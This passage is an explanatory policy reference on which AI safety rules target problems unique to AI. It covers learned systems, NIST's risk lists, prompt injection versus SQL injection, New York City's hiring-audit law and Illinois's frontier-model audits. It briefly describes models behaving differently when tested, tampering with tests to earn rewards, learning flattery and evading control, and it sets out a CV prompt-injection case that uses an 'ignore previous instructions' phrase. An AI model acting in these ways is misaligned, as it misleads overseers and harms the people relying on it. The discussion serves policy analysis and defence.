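# Which proposed AI safety rules address problems unique to AI

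## How learned systems differ from other software, and how to test a rule

AI safety rules are laws and proposed laws that require the people who build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) to take steps against the harm it can do. New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. Illinois has legislated for yearly audits of AI developers, and California for reports of serious incidents. Lawmakers elsewhere have passed or proposed rules on labels for AI-generated content, records of training data, government review before release, and liability for damage. Some of the problems behind these rules, such as discrimination in hiring, are much older than AI. Others did not concern anyone in 1990, such as the risk that a program might turn out to have a skill its makers had not put there.

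Whether a problem predates AI matters for how a legislature drafts a rule to address it. An AI-specific rule applies only to systems that meet a legal definition of AI. A technology-neutral rule names a harm or a duty and applies whatever the technology, and lawyers have long disputed how far the law should prefer such rules. If the problem is older than AI, an AI-specific rule may not cover most cases of it. If the problem comes from the way developers make AI systems, a rule written with ordinary software in mind may require repairs that no one can make. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how AI systems come to behave as they do.

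### How a model learns

Written software follows instructions that people wrote and can read. A payroll program, for example, might include the instruction that hours above forty earn one and a half times the usual rate. Anyone who knows the programming language can find that line and change it. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of training. A task-specific system starts from examples paired with the right answer, which engineers call the ground truth. For instance, the examples might be old loan applications with a record of who repaid. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These are more or less random at the start, and so are the model's predictions. The training program feeds in an example,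 measures how far the prediction is from the right answer, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made the error smaller. If θ stands for the parameters, L(θ) for the average error and η for a small step size, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). After very many steps the errors are small, and the developers check the result on a holdout set, a group of examples they kept out of training.

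General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can learn without anyone supplying the answers. In self-supervision, the training program hides a word in a line of text and the model has to fill it in, so the text itself contains the answer. Most chatbots grew out of a variant in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text before it. Wang and colleagues explain that a model trained this way builds an internal representation of words, which it can then use for tasks it wasn't trained on. Developers usually then fine-tune the model with a smaller set of examples, or have people rate its answers and train it towards the answers that rate well. Fine-tuning adjusts a model that already works, and a company can do it without knowing how the original developer built it.

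Training produces a file of numbers, often billions of them. People choose the data, the measure of error and the training program, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour. The overtime rule in a payroll program can sit on one line, whereas whatever leads a language model to answer a question about overtime is spread across parameters that also affect its answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers can trace parts of this process, but no one can yet work out a large model's behaviour by reading its parameters, as an engineer can by reading a program.

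### What follows from learning

A learned system therefore has no complete specification, a document that states what it should do in every situation. Kroll and Berzins, two computer scientists at the US Naval Postgraduate School, point out that traditional software safety techniques check a program against such a specification, from which engineers can deduce the correct behaviour. For AI, the specification is often implicit or induced from examples. The loan model should treat new applicants as the examples suggest, but the examples give no guidance on an applicant who resembles none of them. Kroll and Berzins count older expert systems among the implicit cases, because people wrote each rule but the program combined the rules in ways that nobody had listed. The problem is therefore older than machine learning, but it has become much worse. Wang and colleagues observe that a task-specific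 system can be tested against an obvious target, over a bounded range of inputs and with reproducible results, and that none of this is true of general-purpose models. Evaluators fall back on benchmarks, often sets of multiple-choice questions, that are only loosely connected with real work. Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which makes them harder to audit.

Learned systems also differ from other software in how their flaws are repaired. When security researchers find a vulnerability in ordinary software, they catalogue it and rate its severity, and the vendor issues a patch. Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) explains that the weakness in a machine-learning model can lie in how it learned its task. An attacker who works out how a face-recognition model operates can fool it with a slightly distorted image, and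 there is no faulty line of code to correct. Feffer, VanHoudnos and colleagues, who study the practice of attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses, write of "unpatchable bugs". Developers can retrain the model, add examples or put a filter around it. These measures make a failure less likely but don't remove its cause, and retraining may disrupt something that used to work, since the same parameters serve many purposes.

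Learned systems can also have abilities that nobody planned. A model trained to predict text can translate, write computer code and work through a legal problem. Its developers find out how well by testing it, and they may not test everything. If a payroll program could break into other computers, that would be evidence of sabotage. A language model could acquire the same ability as a by-product of training on a lot of code, and would have it before anyone had considered whether to release the model.

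Training can also teach the wrong goal, because it improves whatever the developers measure, and the measure is rarely exactly what they want. If they want true answers but train on ratings from the public, training strengthens flattery along with accuracy, because raters like to hear that they are right and the ratings don't separate the two. If they reward a model for writing code that passes a set of tests, it can get the reward by tampering with the tests. Written software pursues a bad objective only if someone wrote one, and a reviewer can find it in the code. Developers of a learned system have to infer its goal from what it does, including in situations they did not think to set up.

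### The replacement test

Learned systems do have these properties, but that doesn't show which problems are new. The sections on individual rules therefore all use one test, which is this reference's own and not prescribed by any statute or standards body. The test asks whether the problem would remain if conventional software, or a person, did the same job. If it would disappear in both cases, it is unique to AI. If it would remain, but the learned system makes it more frequent, easier to cause or harder to detect, AI has made an older problem worse. If it would remain much the same, it is a general problem of software, data or dangerous products. Conventional software can't do some jobs, such as open-ended conversation, so for those the only comparison is with a person.

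The test deliberately leans towards classing problems as old. Andrew Grotto, a former White House director of cybersecurity policy, and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University urged the US government to "adopt a rebuttable presumption that AI risks are extensions" of the risks of other technology. Grotto's examples, as Stanford HAI reports them, were bias, which was a problem in credit scoring long before lenders used AI, and liability for crashes of automated vehicles, since other automated machines had already injured people. The proposal dates from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and some of what has happened since may well rebut the presumption. The proposal is still right to put the burden on those who want a separate law for AI, who should be able to name what existing law misses.

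A weakness of the test is that any problem seems old if it is described broadly enough. A flattering chatbot and a bank clerk who opens unwanted accounts to meet a quota are both chasing the wrong target. The chatbot's problem is new if it is described more specifically, as a manufacturer shipping a product with the wrong target in it and being unable to find the error by inspection. This report therefore describes each problem at the level of detail at which the rule would act. A rule on sales quotas and commissions acts on the broad description, and a rule that tells developers to examine a model before release acts on the specific one.

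### NIST's list of new or increased risks

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the best-known official attempt to say how AI differs. Its executive summary calls the risks of AI systems "in many ways unique", and its Appendix B lists fourteen risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software. New risks and increased risks are separate classes above, but NIST does not specify which of the fourteen are new and which are increased. The table sorts them using the replacement test, so its classes are not NIST's.

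| Risk on NIST's list, shortened | Class | With written software or a person in the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Training data does not represent the setting of use, or no known right answer exists | Enlarged | Hand-made scoring formulas and inexperienced staff go wrong in the same way |
| Dependence on large and complex training data | Unique | Written software has no training data, and nobody assembles millions of examples to train a clerk |
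| Changes during training alter performance fundamentally | Unique | There is no training run to disturb; a bad edit to written software leaves a line that an engineer can find |
| Data goes stale or loses its original context | Enlarged | Old price lists and actuarial tables mislead too |
| Scale and complexity, with up to trillions of decision points | Enlarged | Large written systems already exceed what one engineer can hold in mind |
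| Pre-trained models add statistical uncertainty and make results harder to reproduce | Enlarged | Borrowed code also spreads flaws, though it behaves more predictably |
| Failure modes of emergent properties are hard to predict | Unique | Written software has no large abilities that nobody wrote, and human abilities are familiar |
| Privacy risk from the power to combine data | Enlarged | Data brokers and investigators combine records without AI, more slowly |
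| More frequent maintenance as data and circumstances drift | Enlarged | Tax software needs updating as well, but governments announce new tax rates |
| Opacity and poor reproducibility | Enlarged | People cannot fully explain their judgments, and outsiders seldom see a company's code |
| Immature standards for testing and documentation | Enlarged | Much written software has thin documentation, though engineers know how to do better |
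| Difficulty in testing, or in deciding what to test | Enlarged | A generalist employee is hard to test too; written software has a shorter list of functions |
| Cost of computing for the environment | General | Any large computing job uses electricity and hardware |
| Side effects that only statistics can reveal | Enlarged | Human decisions also have effects visible only in bulk; engineers can often trace those of a program |

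Three of the fourteen count as unique, and one of those, the dependence on training data, is more a source of other problems than a harm in itself. The failure modes of emergent properties are the clearest case. They arise from abilities that nobody wrote down, so they have no equivalent in code reviews or job interviews. Several of the other rows are debatable. Difficulty in testing, for example, might count as unique for the most general models, since an employer can learn more about a person from an examination than a developer can learn about a model from a benchmark. Even with two or three such changes, most of NIST's list would still be older problems that learned systems make worse.

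NIST also lists gaps in earlier guidance, and these claims are narrower and easier to defend. It found that existing frameworks did not comprehensively cover attacks specific to machine learning. These include evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that causes the model to make an error; membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data; and model extraction, which copies a model by querying it. Attackers can also tamper with the training data. NIST still recommended its ordinary cybersecurity and privacy frameworks for much of the remaining work.

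In July 2024, NIST added a companion to the framework for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) covers twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" the technology, a phrase that again groups new problems with existing ones made worse. Six of the twelve definitions, including those for weapons information, cyberattacks, copying of protected works and abusive imagery, begin with "eased" or "lowered barrier", which describes an existing activity that has become easier. Confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content, is closer to a new problem because NIST traces it to the models' design. They reproduce statistical patterns in their training data, and a likely sentence need not be true. NIST left out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so the profile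 is not a judgment on those.

The 2023 framework is under revision. A White House plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST has continued to publish both separate guidance for AI and guidance that integrates AI with other risks. Farmer and Abutouq report that in December 2025 it issued a preliminary draft applying its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. In April 2026 it posted a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure to the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's October bulletin, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), announced a draft under which organisations would manage AI together with cybersecurity, privacy and supply-chain risk, which is roughly what Grotto had asked for. In November the agency published a report on what it called the unique challenges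 of AI incidents, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises.

"SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Donald Trump prefers the term. In September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "AI". Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves the legal definitions of AI unchanged for now. AI-specific rules depend on those definitions, so they still cover the same systems.

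### SQL injection and prompt injection

Two security flaws show what it means for a problem to be unique to AI. The first is SQL injection. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. Suppose a visitor types a customer's name into a page, and the program pastes that text into a command of the form "find the customer whose name is '…'". A visitor who types a quotation mark ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the input as part of the command. If the rest amounts to "or one equals one", which is true of every record, the database returns every customer. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name, and the database fixes the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The database then treats the text only as a value and cannot execute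 it, whatever the visitor types.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter's program tells a language model to score a CV against a job's requirements, then adds the CV's text. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow that instruction. David C warns that security professionals who treat the two flaws as alike will choose the wrong defences. A database processes commands and data separately, and parameterised queries enforce that separation. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts each token from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's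 instructions and the candidate's hidden sentence.

Engineers have tried to add a boundary between instructions and data. They train models to give priority to the developer's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan it for suspicious phrases. David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder but scorns lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack. None of the measures separates instructions from data as the parameterised query did for SQL, and prompt injection may never have a complete fix. SQL injection peaked around 2010, and better defaults have since made it rare. Prompt injection, named in 2022, remains a concern. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attacks on learned systems and the available mitigations. NIST (2026) announced the draft as mainly about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf,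 so an attack on them can expose more.

A human recruiter in the model's place may fall for a forged reference, but if she finds a sentence in a CV that orders her to approve it, she knows that it comes from the candidate and not from her employer. A keyword counter written by a programmer can be fooled by extra keywords hidden in white type, but it will not treat the CV as new orders unless the programmer has made the kind of mistake that programmers know how to fix. The flaw is unique to AI because it disappears when either a person or programmer-written software replaces the model.

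David C's practical advice is nonetheless old. Security engineers have long known about the "confused deputy", a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. In this account, a language model is a deputy that nobody can make immune to such tricks, so the designer should limit what it can do. A model that reads email from strangers should have no more power than a stranger would. Ordinary code should enforce the limits, and someone should keep and check the logs. If the remaining risk is too great, the job may not suit a language model.

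### The Horizon objection

Someone who accepts all this can still think that lawmakers give AI disproportionate attention. Software that people wrote line by line has ruined lives. In *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, Arkoudas argues that errors in conventional software have done far more damage than AI has, and that a difference in technology alone does not justify regulating one more heavily than the other. Arkoudas notes that nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices all run on software, and that each industry's regulator oversees the software used there.

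The hardest case is the British Post Office. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that showed shortfalls when no money was missing. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible. Around 1,000 of them were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, and the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that thirteen people had killed themselves as a result. Horizon used no machine learning, but to a subpostmaster it was as opaque as any neural network. Courts in England and Wales also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants had no access to the records that might have provided it.

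The Horizon case is a complete reply to anyone who thinks AI is dangerous simply because it is opaque. It also shows how much a law confined to AI would miss. A learned system in Horizon's place could have led to much the same scandal, because the institution did most of the damage. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could err, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. In a statement from the Post Office (2025), its current chair attributed the harm to choices that many people made over two decades. Technology-neutral duties to disclose known errors and to prove that a computer's evidence is reliable would have protected the subpostmasters.

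The objection does not defeat the narrower claim that some failures of learned systems need their own remedies. Horizon was opaque because its owner and its supplier kept outsiders away from it. After a civil case forced the disclosure of the supplier's error records, expert witnesses could examine them, and in 2019 the High Court in London found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. An expert with full access to a language model would have a file of numbers and a record of inputs and outputs, but perhaps no agreed account of why the inputs led to the outputs. Arkoudas is right that difference alone does not justify heavier regulation, but it can justify a different kind of regulation where the usual repair or proof is unavailable.

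### Harm, trigger and remedy

Horizon caused a kind of harm that AI could also cause, but its fault could be found with the methods used for written software. A single verdict on a whole rule would hide that difference, so the replacement test has to be applied separately to three parts of the rule. The harm is what lawmakers want to prevent. The trigger is the event that makes the rule apply in a given case, such as a hiring decision, a security breach or a training run above a certain size. The remedy is what the rule then makes someone do or pay.

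An imaginary law might require companies to report every successful prompt injection and restrict the powers of the affected system. The harms it addresses, such as the leak of applicants' personal details or the appointment of an unqualified surgeon, are old ones that a careless clerk could also cause. The trigger is unique to AI, but the remedy, giving less authority to a component that outsiders can fool, is standard practice in computer security. Another law might address an old harm with a remedy specific to learned systems. For example, it might respond to a leak of medical records with an order to retrain the model that leaked them, which would make no sense for written software or a nurse.

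Classifying a problem as one that AI enlarges is only a first step, since a slight enlargement may not merit a law. The useful measure is marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Estimating it requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. NIST notes in a footnote to its 2024 profile that any notion of harm presumes a baseline that the AI system makes worse, and that this baseline is hard to define when the complaint is unequal treatment of two groups. For example, an AI system that favours one group may still treat the other better than the managers it replaced did. NIST avoids this difficulty by using examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would with no AI system.

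For biological weapons, the baseline is easier to state because the alternative source of information is a search engine. NIST reported in the same document that, in the research then available, language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. Much of the relevant knowledge was already public, and an attacker would still need laboratory skill, materials and equipment. The research therefore found a low marginal risk of a severe harm, but it tested only models from 2024 and earlier. Much stronger models have since replaced them, and each needs its own comparison with a search engine.

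## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, starting with software used in hiring. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023 after two postponements. Bias in hiring is an old problem, but the law applies only when a particular kind of software is used, and its success has depended heavily on how the city defined that software.

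### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* covers computational processes derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The process must produce a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer must use it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" when screening people for a job or promotion. A program that ranks CVs or scores applicants for "culture fit" could qualify. Spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters don't count if they play no real part in the decision.

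An employer or employment agency may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Most employers lease these tools, and a vendor's customers can share an audit, but the employer is legally responsible for complying. Before using the tool, the employer must post the date of the audit and a summary of the results on its website, including the source of the data and the figures for each sex and racial group. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and name the qualifications the tool will assess. Applicants can ask for a different form of assessment, but the city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

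The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for thirty days could owe up to $44,000.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for the audit, so an employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can satisfy the law by publishing that result, and can keep using the tool unless another law forbids it. The audit is also much narrower than the safety audits that Illinois will require of AI developers, since the auditor only has to compare how often different groups succeed.

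### The four-fifths calculation

The rules call the result of that comparison the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software puts forward 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%). The impact ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a selection method may be discriminating. *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study of the New York law, describes the guideline as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.80 can prompt an investigation but does not prove that anyone broke the law.

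Federal regulators also consider whether the gap could be due to chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the usual test, which divides the difference between the two rates by the variation one would expect from luck:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the overall selection rate, 102 out of 400 in this example. z is about 2.06, just above the conventional threshold of 1.96. With half as many applicants and the same percentages, z would fall to 1.46. The ratio would still be 0.70, but chance would be a reasonable explanation for the difference.

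New York's rules require audits to report the impact ratio, but not to test whether a difference between groups could be due to chance. In one of the city's worked examples, two women in a group of four scored above the median, which gave the group a ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00.

Neither formula refers to software. If a recruiter or a paper test had selected the same 60 men and 42 women from the 400 applicants, the ratio would still be 0.70. The city took its calculation from 1978 federal guidelines that cover every kind of selection procedure. The legal idea appeared earlier, in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), when the US Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma and passes in two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate, and the company could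 not show that they measured ability to do the work. Local Law 144 therefore addresses a problem that is not unique to AI, and its measure works on any method of selection.

The city did have to adapt the measure for tools that score applicants rather than simply accept or reject them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can underestimate bias because it ignores how the scores are spread. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the twenty highest scores all belong to men. The impact ratio would be 1.00, which indicates parity, even though an employer that interviewed only the top twenty would interview no women.

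### Stand-ins that nobody chose

People can discriminate without mentioning race or sex by using a stand-in for them. A recruiter may favour certain names, or a programmer may write a filter that rejects anyone who has been out of work for a year, which could exclude more women than men. Someone chose these stand-ins, and an investigator can question the recruiter or read the filter. A trained model can pick up a stand-in that nobody chose, because training strengthens whatever helps the model match its examples.

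The best evidence comes from Bommasani and colleagues, who obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that sold screening software. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least fifty current employees from those of people chosen at random from its database. The model recommended applicants who played more like the employees. The games did not openly record race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

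Across all jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. That ratio passes the four-fifths rule, as the company's own researchers had also concluded. US guidelines, however, apply the rule to each job separately. Bommasani and colleagues did the same and found that 10.6% of positions had a ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants and a gap too large to attribute to chance, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. About 26% of applications from Black candidates went to positions with adverse impact.

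An average across jobs can hide a gap in one of them. Suppose that two jobs each attract 100 White and 100 Black applicants, and that the software recommends 50 of the White applicants for each job. It recommends 35 Black applicants for the first job and 55 for the second. The ratio of Black to White recommendation rates is 0.70 for the first job but 0.90 for the two combined. Local Law 144 lets an auditor combine data from several employers, and the city's guidance includes an example of a vendor supplying such data. An accurate audit that follows the rules could therefore miss the kind of gap that matters most under federal law.

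*Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found the same weakness. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, not a significant disparity. But at the shortlisting stage, the impact ratio was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries.

The pymetrics findings are limited because only 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the data come from one vendor and end in 2022. Bommasani and colleagues also did not assess whether the games predicted performance at work, which matters legally because an employer can defend a test with unequal results by showing that it is job-related and necessary. The findings do show that a vendor can leave race out of its inputs, try to correct for bias, and still produce unintended racial gaps.

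By the replacement test, this is an older problem that AI enlarges, since biased recruiters and badly designed filters also rely on stand-ins. A model's stand-ins are harder to find, so outcome statistics are often the best evidence available. New York's rules sensibly require auditors to use records of real applicants when enough exist, since a model that looks balanced in testing may select unevenly among real applicants.

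### The same rejection from many employers

A biased recruiter usually works for one company, but a vendor's model may screen applicants for dozens. Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 pymetrics models each served more than one company, so a rejection from one employer guaranteed a rejection from another that used the same model. Different models also tended to reject the same people. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% received a negative recommendation every time, more than chance would produce. When the researchers ran every applicant through every model, they found that each would have been acceptable to at least one. But people would have had to apply for 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

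For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections almost exactly matched the pattern expected if each company had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that, as far as they know, repeated rejection on this scale is distinctive to algorithmic hiring.

That conclusion goes a little too far, because the comparison is between employers that share a screening service and employers that mostly don't, and a shared service need not use machine learning. If 156 companies had all bought the same paper test and accepted old scores from anyone who had already taken it, the same people would have failed repeatedly. Pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, which a publisher of paper tests could also do. Machine learning makes the problem larger because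 it allows millions of people to be screened the same way at low cost. Local Law 144 does little about this, since its audits compare groups and do not follow individuals from one employer to the next.

### How employers stayed outside the law

Few employers appeared to carry out the audit at all. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black found published results from only five companies about two months after enforcement began. For *Null Compliance*, a more systematic study a few months later, 155 student investigators acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

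The study does not show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and some may have sent their notices by email. Others may have decided that the law did not cover their software. *Applied and Filtered* refers to the 391 as "covered employers", but the students had no way to establish whether the law covered them. The study's title is its term for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell a company that ignores the law from one that the law does not cover.

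The cause lies mostly in the rules the city wrote to implement the law. Under these rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those people reach. Suppose two companies lease the same model. One must have it audited because it gives the model's score 40% of the weight and the interview 30%, while the other needs no audit because it gives the score 30% and the interview 40%. The model could have the same racial bias at both companies, and an applicant could not tell which of them had to disclose it. The law also has no procedure for challenging an employer's own view of whether it is covered.

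The technical part of the law's definition requires that a computer at least partly identify the inputs and how much each one counts, which is close to the distinction between learned systems and written software. The software's role in a decision was harder to define because it depends on office procedures, which a company can describe or rearrange to suit itself. Defining AI in law is also difficult, but that did not cause most of the trouble with New York's law.

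Employers also had a reason not to publish audits. A poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and no federal agency has promised to protect companies that publish. The city's fines may be small compared with the cost of a large discrimination case. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. Vendors may have designed their tools to meet that figure, or employers with worse results may have kept them private, but the published audits don't show which.

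### The State Comptroller's audit

The city agency that enforces the law, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, did little to resolve this uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The staff also made test complaints through the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls never reached the right agency. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

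All 32 companies had already published audits, so the 17 possible violations concern the quality of audits by companies that had at least tried to comply. They do not show how many other companies should have published an audit but did not. The Comptroller found that the agency could look for such companies without waiting for complaints but had rarely done so.

According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review audits more carefully and ask for demonstrations of the software. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified. Because it received so few complaints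 and did not search for violations, the agency would have had difficulty knowing whether they were widespread.

The response since then has focused on enforcement, and the definition of a covered tool has not changed since the 2023 rules. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect tougher investigations under Sam Levine, who took over the agency in 2026 with more money and staff, and advises them to list every automated hiring tool they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that the city's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in November 2026 would let the agency act faster against unconscionable business practices, whatever the technology, but it covers consumers and not job applicants.

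### What discrimination law reaches without a definition

Federal law already forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, age or disability, whatever tool they use. Local Law 144 also expressly leaves the city's own human rights law in force. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a tutoring company's settlement with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had accused the company of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, says the case "established" that existing statutes cover AI hiring tools. A settlement can't establish that, and the software appears to have applied a simple age limit.

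The case is more useful for showing what Local Law 144 would miss. A programmer's instruction to reject everyone over a certain age falls outside the city's definition, because a computer didn't choose the criterion. Even if the definition had covered it, the required audit would have missed the age bias, because it covers only sex, race and ethnicity. Age discrimination law applied regardless of how the software worked.

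General law can also apply to vendors, on whom Local Law 144 imposes no duties. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the software company, not the employers who had rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes another case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. That case tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 with credit bureaus in mind, covers scores from hiring software.

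Defenders of the New York law can reply that a right to sue is of little use to people who don't know they have been wronged. An applicant sees one rejection, not the selection rates for 400 people. *Null Compliance*, though critical of the law, notes that the EEOC would not normally see these figures unless someone complained. It also credits the law with creating a market for auditors and making some information public. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) call for other cities and states to pass similar laws with better data and measures. They run a company that sells auditing software, but their argument does not depend on that. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) presents the law as an example of a city acting where Congress has not.

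Changes in federal policy have strengthened the case for local action. Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued against enforcing the law on disparate impact, the kind of discrimination that impact ratios are used to detect. The memo cannot repeal the law, and private plaintiffs can still sue, but they will need evidence that federal investigators might previously have gathered.

This is a good argument for publishing selection rates, but a weaker one for publishing only those produced by a learned system. The federal guidelines already call for larger employers to keep impact figures for each job, whatever the method of selection, though not to publish them. If New York required employers to post those figures, a company could not avoid the duty by giving the interview more weight than the software. Applicants who would prefer a human recruiter could also compare the recruiters'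 record with the software's, which no law now lets them do. But many more employers would have to report, including some with too few applicants for the ratio to mean much.

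## Yearly safety audits of AI developers in Illinois

An Illinois law requires audits to guard against disasters that have not happened, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon, whereas New York City's auditors work from records of people a hiring tool has already selected or rejected. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, with the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers it will regulate. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first US law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028 and will mostly check whether each developer has followed its own published safety plan.

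### Which developers and which risks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Running that many operations would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Any company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it when releasing it, and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, need a safety framework and an audit.

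A computing threshold makes sense only for learned systems. Nobody can tell what a model will be able to do until it exists, but the developer knows in advance roughly how much computing the training will take. More computing usually produces a more capable model, so lawmakers use it as a proxy for danger. The proxy is imprecise, and a developer that achieved the same abilities with a tenth of the computing could fall outside the act.

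The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. People already commit murders and cyberattacks, and some have made chemical weapons, so most of these harms predate AI.

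Lawmakers also wrote a version of marginal risk into the definition. Information from a model doesn't count if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from another kind of source, so a passage the model repeats from a chemistry textbook is exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption still applies if the model explains the passage to a novice, answers her questions and corrects her mistakes, because only the facts are public.

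### What a safety framework must contain

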